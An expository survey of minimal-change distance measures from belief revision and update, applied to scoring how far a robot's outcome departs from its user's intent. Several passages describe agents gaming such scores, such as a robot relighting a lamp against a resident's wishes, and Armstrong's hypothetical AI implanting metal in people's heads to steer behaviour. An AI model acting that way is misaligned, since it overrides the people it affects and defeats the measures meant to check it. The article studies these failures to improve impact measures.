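# Minimal-change measures of how far an agent's outcome strays from intent

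## States, intent and minimal change

A minimal-change measure defines the distance between two states of the world, which makes it possible to find the smallest change that meets a requirement. Logicians and computer scientists developed such measures mainly in the 1980s and 1990s to work out what a reasoner should believe after learning something that conflicts with earlier beliefs, or after the world has changed. The measures could also be applied to agents, meaning robots or programs that act on someone's behalf. An agent often changes more than its task requires, and the distance between the state its user intended and the state it left behind would measure the excess.

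### Features, states and what a goal leaves out

Any such distance requires a description of the world. In the simplest kind, a person lists a finite number of features that are each either true or false at a given moment, such as "the door is locked" or "the lamp is on". Planning papers call these features "fluents", and logicians call them "atoms". A state assigns true or false to every feature, so a list of *n* features allows 2ⁿ states. Two states can differ only in the features on the list.

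Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel inside a house. Four true-or-false features describe the state of the house: parcel delivered, door locked, lamp on and vase whole. This gives sixteen possible states. At the start, the parcel is undelivered and the other three features are true. The user gives the robot one goal, "parcel delivered", which eight of the sixteen states satisfy. The goal does not distinguish between the one in which nothing else has changed and the one in which the door is unlocked, the lamp is off and the vase is broken.

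Real goals are incomplete because nobody can list everything they want left alone. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, study the problem in STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems. A state is the set of features that are currently true, and a goal is a set of features that must be true at the end. Each action is defined by the features it requires, the features it makes true and the features it makes false; every other feature keeps its value. This convention is one answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of describing an action without listing everything it does not affect. Goals have no such convention, so a goal that doesn't mention a vase can be met whatever happens to the vase. Klassen and McIlraith take the vase example from Amodei and colleagues, who warned in 2016 that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express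 indifference over other aspects".

Klassen and McIlraith define a side effect as a change that the agent's plan brings about but that is not part of the goal. A side effect is not necessarily a fault, since some are welcome and others are unavoidable. For example, if the robot can only get in by unlocking the door and has no way to lock it again, every successful plan leaves the door unlocked. When nobody has specified which changes are bad, Klassen and McIlraith suggest a conservative policy: among the plans that reach the goal, choose one whose final state is as close as possible to the initial state. The designer chooses how to measure distance. Their simplest measure counts side effects, and they note that a broken vase could carry more weight than other changes. They also concede that the feature list may be unable to express that the vase is broken, and that no choice of distance fixes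 this.

A few more terms fix what the distance compares. The outcome is the state the agent leaves behind. The reference state is the state someone compares it with, here the one the user intended: parcel delivered, door locked, lamp on, vase whole. The difference set contains the features on which the two disagree. Suppose the robot delivers the parcel in every case, but with three different results:

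- Outcome A: the door is unlocked. The difference set is {door}.
- Outcome B: the door is unlocked and the lamp is off. The difference set is {door, lamp}.
- Outcome C: the vase is broken. The difference set is {vase}.

If the user wanted the lamp on, A is clearly better than B. Whether C is worse than B depends on the measure.

### Minimal change in the logic of belief

The idea that new information should disturb old beliefs as little as possible predates any formal version of it. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, find it in the pragmatist philosophers Peirce and James, but credit later authors with making it systematic. The most influential of these were Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM theory its name, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón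 and Makinson came to the subject from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from the logic of conditional sentences.

The AGM theory represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. Its three operations are expansion, which adds a sentence and removes nothing; contraction, which removes a sentence; and revision, which adds a sentence and removes whatever must go to keep the set consistent. Belief revision in this sense corrects beliefs about an unchanged world when new information contradicts them.

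Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. For example, a neighbour believes that the parcel has arrived, the door is locked, the lamp is on and the vase is whole. She then learns that the door is unlocked, so she must give up "the door is locked". But she also believed "the door is locked or the lamp is off", because it follows from the door's being locked. If she keeps that belief and adds the news, she must conclude that the lamp is off and give up her belief that it is on. Nobody would reason this way, yet the result is consistent. The AGM recipe first withdraws the belief that conflicts with the news. It takes the largest subsets of her beliefs that do not imply that the door is locked, selects the best of them by a criterion it leaves open, and keeps only the beliefs they share. Then it adds the news.

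Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the theory does not rest on minimal change, even though that looks like the obvious way to fill the gap. He collects statements from the many years in which researchers presented it as the principle behind the whole theory. Part of his case is a short proof that the most natural way to compare belief changes never works. That method lists the sentences each person has started or stopped believing, and counts one change as smaller if its list is contained in the other. In the neighbour's case, she might hear about the door and keep all her beliefs about the parcel, the lamp and the vase. A more forgetful neighbour starts with the same beliefs and hears the same news, but ends up with no view about the lamp. The forgetful neighbour seems to have changed her mind more, but her list doesn't contain the careful neighbour's, because the careful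 neighbour has gained a belief that she lacks, "the door is unlocked and the lamp is on". Nor is her list contained in the careful neighbour's, since she has lost "the door is locked or the lamp is on", which the careful neighbour still believes. Rott proves that the same thing happens with any two different revisions that accept information contradicting the earlier beliefs.

Every revision in AGM theory must satisfy a set of postulates. Ribeiro and Wassermann (2014) point out in *Minimal Change in AGM Revision for Non-Classical Logics* that none of the six basic postulates is a principle of minimal change. If a neighbour learns that the door is unlocked and forgets everything she knew about the parcel, the lamp and the vase, her revision still satisfies all six. Alchourrón and Makinson had already noticed this in 1982.

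The size of a change is therefore usually measured over states rather than sentences. In 1988 Adam Grove modelled a person's beliefs as the set of states she considers possible, surrounded by spheres of other states at increasing distances. To revise her beliefs, she moves to the nearest states in which the new information is true. Grove proved that this procedure matches the AGM constructions whose selections follow a consistent ranking. The proof shows that a suitable ordering exists, but not that it measures similarity in any ordinary sense. Rott observes that one could technically reverse the ordering and move to the farthest states. "Near" therefore still needs a definition, and Dalal made one of the earliest concrete proposals in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (1988), where the smallest possible change is a change in the truth value of a single feature. Dalal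 allowed that there may be several notions of minimality.

Belief update is the companion problem of changing beliefs when the world itself has changed. The encyclopedia illustrates the contrast with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. A report that the book is there implies that the magazine is not, but a report that someone has just put a book there implies nothing about the magazine. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), argued that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe update, partly because update and revision treat sets of possible states differently. Their examples of update include the changes a robot causes by acting.

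*Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) shows most clearly why the distance should be measured between states. Its example also involves a robot, which moves things about a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. The room becomes stuffy if objects block both ducts. A newspaper lies on one, and the owner asks the robot to put the television on the other. An earlier method, by Ginsberg and Smith, predicted the result by keeping as many of the written sentences about the room as possible. If "the room is not stuffy" was one of those sentences, the method allowed two results, either that the room turned stuffy or that the newspaper flew off its duct. If that sentence followed from the others but wasn't written down, the method allowed only the stuffy room. The prediction therefore depended on how the room was described, even though the room itself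 was the same. Winslett argued that Ginsberg and Smith had minimised change in the description of the world and mistaken it for change in the world, and proposed comparing the states themselves, feature by feature.

### Turning the distance round

In update, the reasoner knows the old state *s* and some condition that now holds, and uses distance to predict the rest of the new state. If *d*(*s*, *t*) is the distance from *s* to a state *t*, the prediction is the state *t* that minimizes *d*(*s*, *t*) among those that meet the condition. Scoring an agent instead starts with a fixed reference state *r* and a known outcome *o*, and the score is the distance *d*(*r*, *o*).

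There are four main candidates for *d*. The all-or-nothing measure gives 0 if the outcome matches the reference state exactly and 1 otherwise. The counting measure gives the number of features in the difference set. The inclusion measure gives no number at all: it ranks one outcome closer than another only if its difference set is a proper subset of the other's, that is, if every one of its deviations also occurs in the other outcome, which has at least one more. The weighted measure adds up weights attached to the features in the difference set. Suppose the user sets the weights at 10 for the vase, 3 for the door and 1 for the lamp. (The parcel needs no weight here, since it arrives in all three outcomes.)

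| Outcome | Difference set | All-or-nothing | Counting | Inclusion | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {door} | 1 | 1 | closer than B | 3 |
| B | {door, lamp} | 1 | 2 | farther than A | 4 |
| C | {vase} | 1 | 1 | not comparable with A or B | 10 |

Counting ranks the broken vase (C) level with the unlocked door (A), and both ahead of the unlocked door with the lamp off (B). The weighted measure ranks C last by a wide margin. Inclusion ranks A ahead of B but does not rank C against either, and the all-or-nothing measure scores all three the same. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the weighted scores depend on numbers that somebody had to choose. With a weight of 2 for the vase, C would have ranked best.

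The same disagreement arises in logic when new information leaves a choice open. Suppose all was in order, and a report now says that either the vase has broken, or someone has unlocked the door and switched off the lamp. The broken vase is the smaller change by counting, one change against two, but the door and lamp are the smaller change by weight, 4 against 10. Inclusion keeps both possibilities. If the report says only that the door is now unlocked, counting, inclusion and any positive weights all give outcome A, because every other state with an unlocked door contains that change and more. The all-or-nothing measure instead makes all eight states with an unlocked door equally near, which is the forgetful revision that Ribeiro and Wassermann describe.

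A minimal-change distance can be useful in logic without having been shown to be a reliable score, so using one to score agents needs its own argument. Belief-change researchers did not design these distances for that purpose. Dalal discusses databases, diagnosis and counterfactual reasoning as applications. Winslett uses a robot example, but the task is to predict the results of the robot's actions, not to score them. Klassen and McIlraith connect side effects to the frame problem but cite no work on belief revision or update.

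The definitions use only two states and a list of features, so their mathematical properties hold whether the states represent someone's beliefs or the results of a robot's actions. The reasons for calling a small distance good do not carry over so easily. Someone making a prediction wants near states to be the likely ones, whereas a user wants them to be the ones that do little harm. A single change may be both likely and trivial, as when a lamp that often fails goes out. Prediction also requires only the nearest states, while scoring requires comparing outcomes that are all some distance from the intended state, and the size of the gaps between them may matter. Finally, an agent chosen or trained for low scores may adapt its behavior to the measure, unlike the weather, which is unaffected by how a logician defines distance.

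There is also no settled theory of minimal change to use. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change* (1994) concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Herzig and Rifi's *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* examines ten update operations and finds that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. It argues that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

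A minimal-change measure used as a score has to pass three tests that its inventors had less reason to set. It passes the description test if the score stays the same when someone describes the same states with a different set of features. It passes the grain test if the score doesn't change merely because someone has divided the world more finely, for instance by listing a vase's body, neck and handle as separate features. It passes the gaming test if an agent can't lower its score without bringing the outcome closer to what its user intended.

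## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

The parcel example has so far assumed that someone can write down the state the user intended. Usually nobody can, so a designer has to use some other reference state. The obvious candidates are the state before the agent acted, the state that would have resulted had it done nothing, the state the user expected, and any state that satisfies the request.

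They can give different counts even in a simple case. Suppose the robot delivers the parcel and leaves the door unlocked, and meanwhile a resident switches off the lamp. The house ends up in outcome B, with the door unlocked and the lamp off, but the robot caused only the first of those changes. A fair count would therefore be 1, but none of the four candidates gives that number.

| Reference state | Features on which outcome B differs | Count |
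|---|---|---|
| Before the robot acted | parcel, door, lamp | 3 |
| Had the robot done nothing | parcel, door | 2 |
| What the user expected | door, lamp | 2 |
| Nearest state that satisfies the request | none | 0 |

### The initial state and the do-nothing state

The initial state is the easiest baseline to obtain, because the robot can record it before starting work. But comparing with it counts the delivery as a deviation, so a robot that never leaves its charger gets a perfect score. Klassen and McIlraith's policy avoids this by comparing only plans that reach the goal. The delivered parcel adds one point to every such plan, so it doesn't change their ranking by count.

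The lamp is a harder problem. Amodei and colleagues objected in 2016 that an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist every change, including natural processes and other people's actions. In the example, the robot could lower its count from 3 to 2 by switching the lamp back on against the resident's wishes. The objection applies to a house with people in it, but not to a STRIPS problem, where only the agent's actions change anything and any difference from the initial state is therefore the agent's doing.

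Comparing the outcome with the do-nothing state is meant to exclude changes that would have happened anyway, so the lamp is no longer counted. But somebody has to predict a course of events that never took place and decide what "nothing" means. Amodei and colleagues point out that for a robot carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may be far from passive.

This comparison also counts some changes it shouldn't. It still counts the parcel's delivery, though a designer can fix that by marking the parcel as delivered in the do-nothing state, which gives the correct count of 1 here. The fix doesn't exclude the later effects of the delivery. If the resident would have sat up waiting for the parcel, but instead turns off the lamp and goes to bed when it arrives, the lamp counts against the robot. The fix also doesn't stop the comparison from penalizing a robot for preventing harm. If a cat was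 about to knock over the vase, the vase is broken in the do-nothing state, so a robot that moves the cat has one more change counted against it than a robot that lets the vase fall.

Whether these are faults depends on what the score is for. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, distinguishes an AI that should have little influence on the world from one that should do little harm while completing a task. Suppose the average surface temperature of Venus rises by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. Anyone worried about harm would accept that in exchange for the cure, but anyone trying to limit the AI's influence should be alarmed, because only an immensely powerful system could have done it. The do-nothing state is a suitable comparison for limiting influence, and an AI can always reach it by staying idle. Armstrong describes the resulting measure as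 closer to no-impact than low-impact, since designers then need tricks to get any useful work out of the AI.

### The state the user expected

People who ask for something usually have some picture of how things will look afterwards. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, use that picture as the reference state. Their measure, goal state divergence, allows for the possibility that the user is wrong about the robot. The user has a model *M*ᴴ, which contains her beliefs about the initial state and about what the robot's actions do, and she expects a plan πᴴ. The robot has its own model *M*ᴿ and follows a plan πᴿ. Both models use the same features and the same stated goal. If end(π, *M*) is the final state of plan π according to model *M*, the divergence is

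GSD = end(πᴴ, *M*ᴴ) Δ end(πᴿ, *M*ᴿ),

where Δ stands for the difference set of the two states. Its size is the counting measure.

Sikes and colleagues give the example of a greenhouse where plants sit under heat lamps. A user asks a robot to water the plants and expects it to use a watering pail, not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot picks the hose because that is the most efficient plan, and splashes the lamps, which shatter and set the plants on fire. Sikes and colleagues want to prevent such surprises by changing the surroundings in advance, for example by removing the hose or covering the lamps.

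To do that, the designer needs to know the divergence before anyone acts. Even a designer who knows the user's model may not know which of several plans the user has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues bound the divergence from both sides. They compare every plan valid in the user's model with every plan valid in the robot's and count the features that differ in each pair. The largest count is the worst case, and the smallest is the best case.

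Suppose the user thinks the robot can either pass the parcel through a hatch, leaving everything else in order, or come in by the door and leave it unlocked (outcome A). In fact the hatch is too small, and all the robot's plans end either in B or in C, where the vase is broken. The hatch outcome differs from B in two features and from C in one. A differs from B in one feature, the lamp, and from C in two, the door and the vase. The best case is therefore 1 and the worst case 2. Because the best case is above zero, the user will be surprised whatever the robot does.

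An ordinary planning program can find both bounds. Sikes and colleagues give it two copies of every feature, one for the user's beliefs and one for the robot's world. The program must complete a plan in each copy and then compare the features one at a time. For the worst case, each agreement carries a larger penalty than the longest possible plan and each disagreement carries none, so the solution with the lowest total penalty has the most disagreement. Reversing the penalties gives the best case.

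The worst case can be far too pessimistic, because it includes plans nobody would expect. Some valid plan has the robot fetch the hose no matter how far away it is, so only removing the hose lowers the bound.

The experiments tested how quickly a program could find the smallest set of changes to the surroundings that brought both bounds to zero. Sikes and colleagues took five problems from each of five standard planning domains. For each problem, they created five versions of the user's model, each by deleting five random facts from the initial state. In Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, the program took between 72 and 118 seconds on average, compared with 387 to 454 for a search through every possible set of changes. In the elevator problems it took about 4 seconds, compared with 18 to 20. The speedup was smallest in the logistics problems, at 30 to 33 seconds compared with 48 to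 50.

These are running times, so they don't show whether a smaller divergence means less harm. Sikes and colleagues also rewrote the goals so that all plans ended in the same state, which made it possible for the worst-case divergence to be zero. Divergence could then come only from the user's mistaken beliefs about the starting state, not from vague goals, which are a large part of the reason for wanting such a measure.

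Comparing the outcome with the state the user expected also produces errors. It counts the resident's lamp, because the user didn't expect anyone to touch it. It would count the lamp in the same way if the lamp had been off all along and the user merely thought it was on. It also counts departures from expectations that she doesn't care about. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), a user asks a household robot for tea and describes how to make it: put a ladder by the cupboard, climb up, fetch the good leaves and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders. If it gets the good leaves another way, the user should be perfectly happy, but the final state still differs from the one she expected if the feature list records the use of the ladder.

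### Intent as a set of acceptable states

The tea example suggests that intent is usually less specific than an expected state and more specific than a request. If every state that satisfies "parcel delivered" counts as intended, every successful delivery scores zero, so an agent could exploit the request's vagueness.

Mechergui and Sreedharan define the gap precisely. The user has a true goal *G*\*, a set of features that must hold at the end, and states only part of it. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has a plan that satisfies the stated part but not *G*\*. The acceptable states are then those that satisfy *G*\*. In our example, the user wants the parcel delivered, the door locked and the vase whole, but doesn't care about the lamp. There are therefore two acceptable states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. Outcome B differs from the nearer one only in the door, so it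 correctly scores 1.

Somebody still has to find out what *G*\* is. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that if the user has described a plan, *G*\* is contained in the final state she believes the plan would produce, so the robot can ask her about particular features of that state. Asking whether she has left anything out is unlikely to work, because people don't think of everything they take for granted. A person asking for tea wouldn't think to say that it should contain water.

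A set of good states is also a poor guide when the agent can't get near any of them. Armstrong imagines an AI whose reference set contains worlds with no cancer and no terrible side effects. If it can't reach such a world, it has to trade one kind of deviation against another, perhaps in ways nobody would choose. It might put metal in everyone's heads to control their brains, accept a small penalty for the metal, and then direct human behaviour to bring all the other variables close to their ideal values.

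### Revision and update

Uncertainty is another reason to work with sets of states. The user may not know what state the house was in when the robot arrived, or the robot may not know which of two things she wants. Belief revision and belief update measure distance from a set of states in different ways, so the distinction between them matters here.

Let *K* be the states someone considers possible beforehand and *N* the states in which the new information is true. To revise, she keeps the states in *N* whose distance to the nearest state in *K* is smallest. To update, she takes each state in *K* separately, finds the states in *N* closest to it, and pools the results. The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) traces this state-by-state approach to Winslett, and credits Katsuno and Mendelzon with the rule that each state has its own ordering of which states are closer to it. *Selective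 Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) allows a reasoner to accept a weaker claim than the one reported, but still updates each state separately.

The example of the book and the magazine, which comes from Katsuno and Mendelzon, shows how the two procedures reach different answers. In the version told by Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, one of the two objects is on the floor and a robot receives an order to put the book there. Afterwards the book is certainly on the floor. The numbers of features that would have to change are:

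| Possible beforehand | Afterwards: book only | Afterwards: book and magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | 0 | 1 |
| Magazine only | 2 | 1 |

Revision uses the smallest number in the whole table, which is the 0, so the magazine isn't on the floor. Update uses the smallest number in each row. If the book was already on the floor, nothing changed, and if the magazine was, it is still there and the book is now there too. Update therefore leaves open whether the magazine is on the floor.

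Update is the better model for an agent that has changed the world, and the choice of model can affect the agent's score. Suppose the user wants the lamp left as it was but can't remember whether it was on. The robot delivers the parcel, and the lamp is now off. If she pools the two reference states and takes the nearer one, the robot scores 0, because the lamp-off state matches exactly. If each possible starting state keeps its own reference state, the robot scores 0 if the lamp was off at the start and 1 if it was on. With a record of the starting state, she could then tell which score applies. The pooled score is 0 in either case, so it would hide the change even from someone who had that record.

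Revision is appropriate when a user is correcting a misunderstanding. Suppose the robot thinks she wants either the hall lamp or the porch lamp on, but not both, and she says she meant the hall lamp. Her wish hasn't changed, so the robot should revise its belief and conclude that she wants the porch lamp off. If it updated instead, it would treat her remark as a change in her wishes, and would have to allow that she might now want both lamps on. Updating would be right if she had changed her mind.

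A reasoner who knows the agent's actions has less need to guess which changes were minimal. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) defines update by an action instead of a sentence. A table of transitions lists what the action does in each state, and the reasoner applies it to every state she considers possible. If she dips white litmus paper into an unknown liquid, for example, she is left with two possibilities: an acid and red paper, or a base and blue paper. With a log of a robot's actions and a reliable account of their effects, she could work out the possible states of the house in the same way.

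Without a log, update can put the blame in the wrong place. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern model belief change over whole histories, which they rank by plausibility before any observation. Each observation eliminates the histories that contradict it and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. They show that revision and update both work this way but start from different assumptions. For revision, the features never change their truth value, and any two sets of histories are comparable in plausibility. For update, any sequence of states is possible, and the reasoner compares two histories at the first point where they differ and prefers the one with the smaller change there, no matter how strange the later events are.

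Update therefore postpones anything unusual for as long as possible. In Friedman and Halpern's example, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank, goes indoors for a while, and comes out to find the car where she left it. A little later she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key, so the natural explanation is that he used the car while she was inside. But update selects the history in which nothing changes until the fuel inexplicably vanishes at the end, because the husband's trip would be an earlier change. Friedman and Halpern concede that this result is partly an artefact of their representation, but they regard that representation as the most straightforward reading of Katsuno and Mendelzon's account.

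A similar mistake could easily happen with the vase. At noon, the user looks into the hall from a spot where she can't see the vase, and notices nothing odd. The robot comes at one, and at two she finds the vase broken. If she reasons by update, she concludes that it broke after noon, even if the house was full of children that morning.

Friedman and Halpern also prove that if a reasoner's beliefs were correct before a change, they remain correct after update, provided that no state compatible with her observation is closer to the old state than the real new one is. They consider this condition plausible for databases but less so for reasoning about actions. Irreversible changes cause further trouble, because update in its standard form allows every sequence of states, including those in which a broken glass vase, one of their examples, becomes whole again.

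Part of the remedy is to record times. "The door was locked at noon" stays true even if someone unlocks the door later. Friedman and Halpern show that if every feature has a time attached, a system that performs update comes very close to meeting the requirements for revision. The main exception is that some histories may remain incomparable in plausibility, which several variants of revision allow. With dated features, the user can correct her belief about the state of the vase at noon and then work out again what the robot should have left behind.

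### The distance from an outcome to a set

Once intent is a set of states, its distance from an outcome can be the distance to the nearest member, the distance to the farthest member, or the sum of the distances to all of them. Suppose the user would like the house either ready for a guest, with the door unlocked and the lamp on, or shut up for the night, with the door locked and the lamp off. The parcel should arrive and the vase should be whole in both cases. The counts for the three outcomes are:

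| Outcome | To "guest" | To "night" | Nearest | Worst case | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: door unlocked, lamp on | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B: door unlocked, lamp off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C: door locked, lamp on, vase broken | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The nearest distance favours A, which is exactly one of the states she wanted, while the worst-case distance favours B, which is neither of them. The sum ranks A and B equally.

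If the user would be content with either state, the nearest distance is the right one, and preferring B makes no sense. The worst-case distance is easier to defend if she wants one particular state and the robot doesn't know which, because B will be wrong by at most one feature. But that argument is about what the robot should do while it is uncertain. Once she has said which state she wanted, the robot's score should depend on that state alone.

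The sum can give an outcome a worse score when the user accepts more states. If only the guest state is acceptable, A scores 0. Adding the night state raises the score to 2, and adding a third state, with the door unlocked and the lamp off, raises it to 3, even though A was acceptable throughout. Dividing by the number of states would slow the growth, but A still wouldn't score 0.

Haret (2021), in *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators*, treats the distance between what a reasoner expected and what turns out to be true as a measure of surprise. Dalal's method of revision uses the smallest distance, so it is optimistic about how surprised the reasoner will be, while the worst-case version is cautious. Haret proposes a relative measure, which subtracts the surprise that was unavoidable given the options. For an expected state *v*, a possible result *w* and a set of options *N*, the relative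 surprise is *d*(*v*, *w*) minus the distance from *v* to the nearest member of *N*. The reasoner picks the result that minimizes the largest relative surprise over all the states she thought possible.

The relative measure could be useful for scoring because it counts only the departures from intent that an agent could have avoided. Suppose the user intended the door to be locked, the lamp on and the vase whole, but the robot could reach only outcomes A, B and C, which differ from that intent in 1, 2 and 1 ways. Subtracting the unavoidable 1 leaves 0, 1 and 0, so a robot that had to unlock the door no longer scores worse for it. An unlocked door and a broken vase still count equally, however. The scorer also needs a list of everything the robot could have done, and the list can alter the ranking. In Haret's worked example, a reasoner expects that either none of five countries will meet their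 emissions targets or the first four will. She then learns that the truth is one of those two or a third possibility, that the first, second and fifth will. The relative measure selects the third possibility. If the new information had also ruled out "none", the measure would have selected "the first four", even though "none" was not selected before.

The outcome may be a set too. If no camera covers the vase, the scorer knows only that it is either whole or broken. Measuring the distance between two sets of states is a problem that Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig (2025), in *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5*, face for a different reason. S5 is a logic for statements about what is possible and what is necessary, and one of its models is simply a set of states, the ways things could be, with one marked as actual. They compare three distances:

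- The Hausdorff distance takes every state in either set, finds how far it is from the nearest state in the other set, and reports the largest of these numbers.
- The injection distance pairs each state in the smaller set with a different state in the larger one, as cheaply as possible. It adds up the distances within the pairs, and for each state left over it adds the total number of features.
- The summed distance adds up the nearest distances for all the states in both sets.

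If the feature list contains only the vase and the one acceptable state is "whole", only the summed distance distinguishes a possible breakage from a certain one. When the vase may be whole or broken, all three distances are 1. When it is certainly broken, the Hausdorff and injection distances are still 1, but the summed distance is 2, because it counts the step between "whole" and "broken" once in each direction.

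Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues also favour the summed distance, for reasons concerning belief revision. They propose three postulates for minimal change in this logic, one of which requires someone who learns that a thing is possible to keep every belief compatible with that possibility. Revision by the summed distance satisfies all three, while revision by either of the other distances satisfies only one.

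The summed distance nevertheless depends on which features are listed, even irrelevant ones. Suppose someone believes that the vase is necessarily broken and learns that it is necessarily whole. If the vase is the only feature listed, she just accepts what she learned. If the lamp is also listed, revising by the summed distance makes her conclude as well that the lamp is either necessarily on or necessarily off, though she has learned nothing about it. This happens because smaller sets of possibilities have fewer distances to add up, so the nearest models are those with the fewest possibilities consistent with what she learned.

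## Counting the changed features

If *r* and *o* are the sets of features true in the reference state and in the outcome, the counting measure is

*d*(*r*, *o*) = |*r* Δ *o*|,

where the bars stand for the size of the difference set. Coding theorists know it as Hamming distance. With *n* features it runs from 0 to *n*, and it is a distance in the strict mathematical sense: it is 0 only for identical states, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never shortens it. In the four-feature house, any given state has four others at distance 1, six at distance 2, four at distance 3 and one at distance 4.

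The count is the same in both directions, so breaking a vase and mending a broken one both score 1. It therefore can't show that one change is more difficult or unexpected than the other. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) remark in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* that a distance representing difficulty or unexpectedness may well be longer one way than the other.

### Dalal's operator

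Dalal defined revision using one basic step, which takes a set of states and adds every state that differs from some member in a single feature. A reasoner starts with the states her beliefs allow. If the new information is false in all of them, she applies the step repeatedly until the information is true in at least one state. She then keeps every state in the set in which the information is true.

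Suppose a neighbour believes that the parcel has arrived and the vase is whole. She also believes that the house is either ready for a guest (door unlocked, lamp on) or shut up for the night (door locked, lamp off). Then she learns that the parcel never came and the vase is broken. The sixteen states of the house lie at these distances from her beliefs:

| Distance | States at that distance | States that fit the news |
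|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

She stops after two steps with two states, and in both the parcel is missing and the vase is broken. In one the house is ready for a guest and in the other it is shut up for the night, so she still believes that the lamp is on exactly when the door is unlocked. Under the all-or-nothing measure, she would have had to give up that belief. She keeps both states because of what Dalal calls fairness, the principle that nobody should choose arbitrarily among equally good candidates.

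In a second case, adapted from Dalal's paper, the neighbour believes that the door is locked and the lamp is on, then learns that at least one of these is false. Under Dalal's operator, she concludes that exactly one is false, so the count preserves her belief that at least one is true. Under four earlier methods that Dalal compares with it, she concludes only what she was told, which leaves open that both are false.

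The reasoner can do this without listing states. She makes two copies of the sentence that sums up her beliefs, replaces one feature with "true" in the first and "false" in the second, and joins the copies with "or". The new sentence keeps everything the old one implied about the other features. Doing this separately for each feature and joining all the results with "or" widens her beliefs by one step. "The door is locked and the lamp is on" becomes "the door is locked or the lamp is on", and adding the news gives the answer above.

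### Postulates and a complete ranking

Aravanis (2025) sets out the modern list of eight AGM postulates for revision in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*. The six basic ones require, among other things, that the reasoner accept new information, stay consistent if the information is consistent, and just add it if it doesn't conflict with her beliefs. The other two together require that learning two pieces of information at once have the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second, if the second is compatible with what she believes after that revision.

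Dalal's operator satisfies all eight postulates. Dalal proved this for a slightly different list of seven, and the result for the eight follows from a theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon. They showed that the postulates hold exactly when the reasoner moves to the nearest states that fit the news, as in Grove's model. Nearness here comes from a ranking of all states that allows ties and has only the states she already thinks possible at the bottom. Counting changed features always gives such a ranking, because any two whole numbers can be compared and only the states she already thinks possible have distance 0.

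Satisfying the postulates is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. According to *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015), every operator based on a distance satisfies an equivalent set, including the one based on the all-or-nothing measure. The postulates also use only the order of the distances. Lehmann and colleagues require that any two distances be comparable but not that they can be added, and squaring every count would leave Dalal's revisions unchanged. The postulates therefore don't support the claim that an outcome with two changes is twice as bad as an outcome with one, and anyone averaging scores over many tasks would be relying on that claim.

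Lehmann and colleagues identify one advantage of starting from a distance between states, which is that a single distance generates the rankings for every set of beliefs. Earlier constructions gave each set its own ranking, unconnected to the others. A scorer benefits similarly, because the same count applies to every reference state.

### Forbus's count for update

*Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation* (Forbus, 1988), published the same year as Dalal's paper, used a count to predict the results of actions. Qualitative simulation divides a physical system's behaviour into broad states, such as "the water is heating up" and "the water is boiling", and works out which can follow which. Forbus wanted to include an agent's possible actions, such as moving a pot or turning a knob. A STRIPS-style description lists an action's direct effects, but the simulation still has to determine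 the rest of the resulting state.

Forbus's algorithm first collects all the states in which the action's direct effects hold. It then discards those that would require a quantity to skip intermediate values, unless that would discard every state. From the rest, it keeps the states that share the most assumptions with the state before the action. If every state specifies values for the same features, these are also the states with the fewest changed features. More than one state may remain. For example, when someone opens the relief valve on a boiler that is still making steam, the pressure might rise, fall or hold steady.

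Forbus tried the algorithm on a kitchen with a table, a tap, a stove and a movable pot. It produced 244 situations, compared with an upper limit of 307,200 from multiplying out all the choices. Actions caused all but 78 of the 1,054 transitions between situations, and the resulting map contained correct plans for boiling water.

Forbus uses the same count as Dalal but measures it from the particular state in which the action took place, as update requires. Friedman and Halpern restate Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem that an update operator satisfies their eight update postulates exactly when some distance between states generates it.

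### Side effects in planning

Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Xu define their conservative policy exactly by counting what they call fluent side effects. A feature counts as one if it was false at the start, is true at the end and is not in the goal, or if it was true at the start and is false at the end. A plan that reaches the goal is fluent-preserving if no other plan that reaches the goal has fewer fluent side effects.

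Ordinary planning programs look for the plan with the lowest total penalty, so Klassen and McIlraith rewrite the problem to penalize side effects. Once the robot has reached its goal, the program must tick off every feature that the goal doesn't mention. Ticking off an unchanged feature adds nothing to the total, and ticking off a changed one adds 1. The robot's real actions add nothing, so the plan with the lowest total is the one with the fewest side effects, however long it is.

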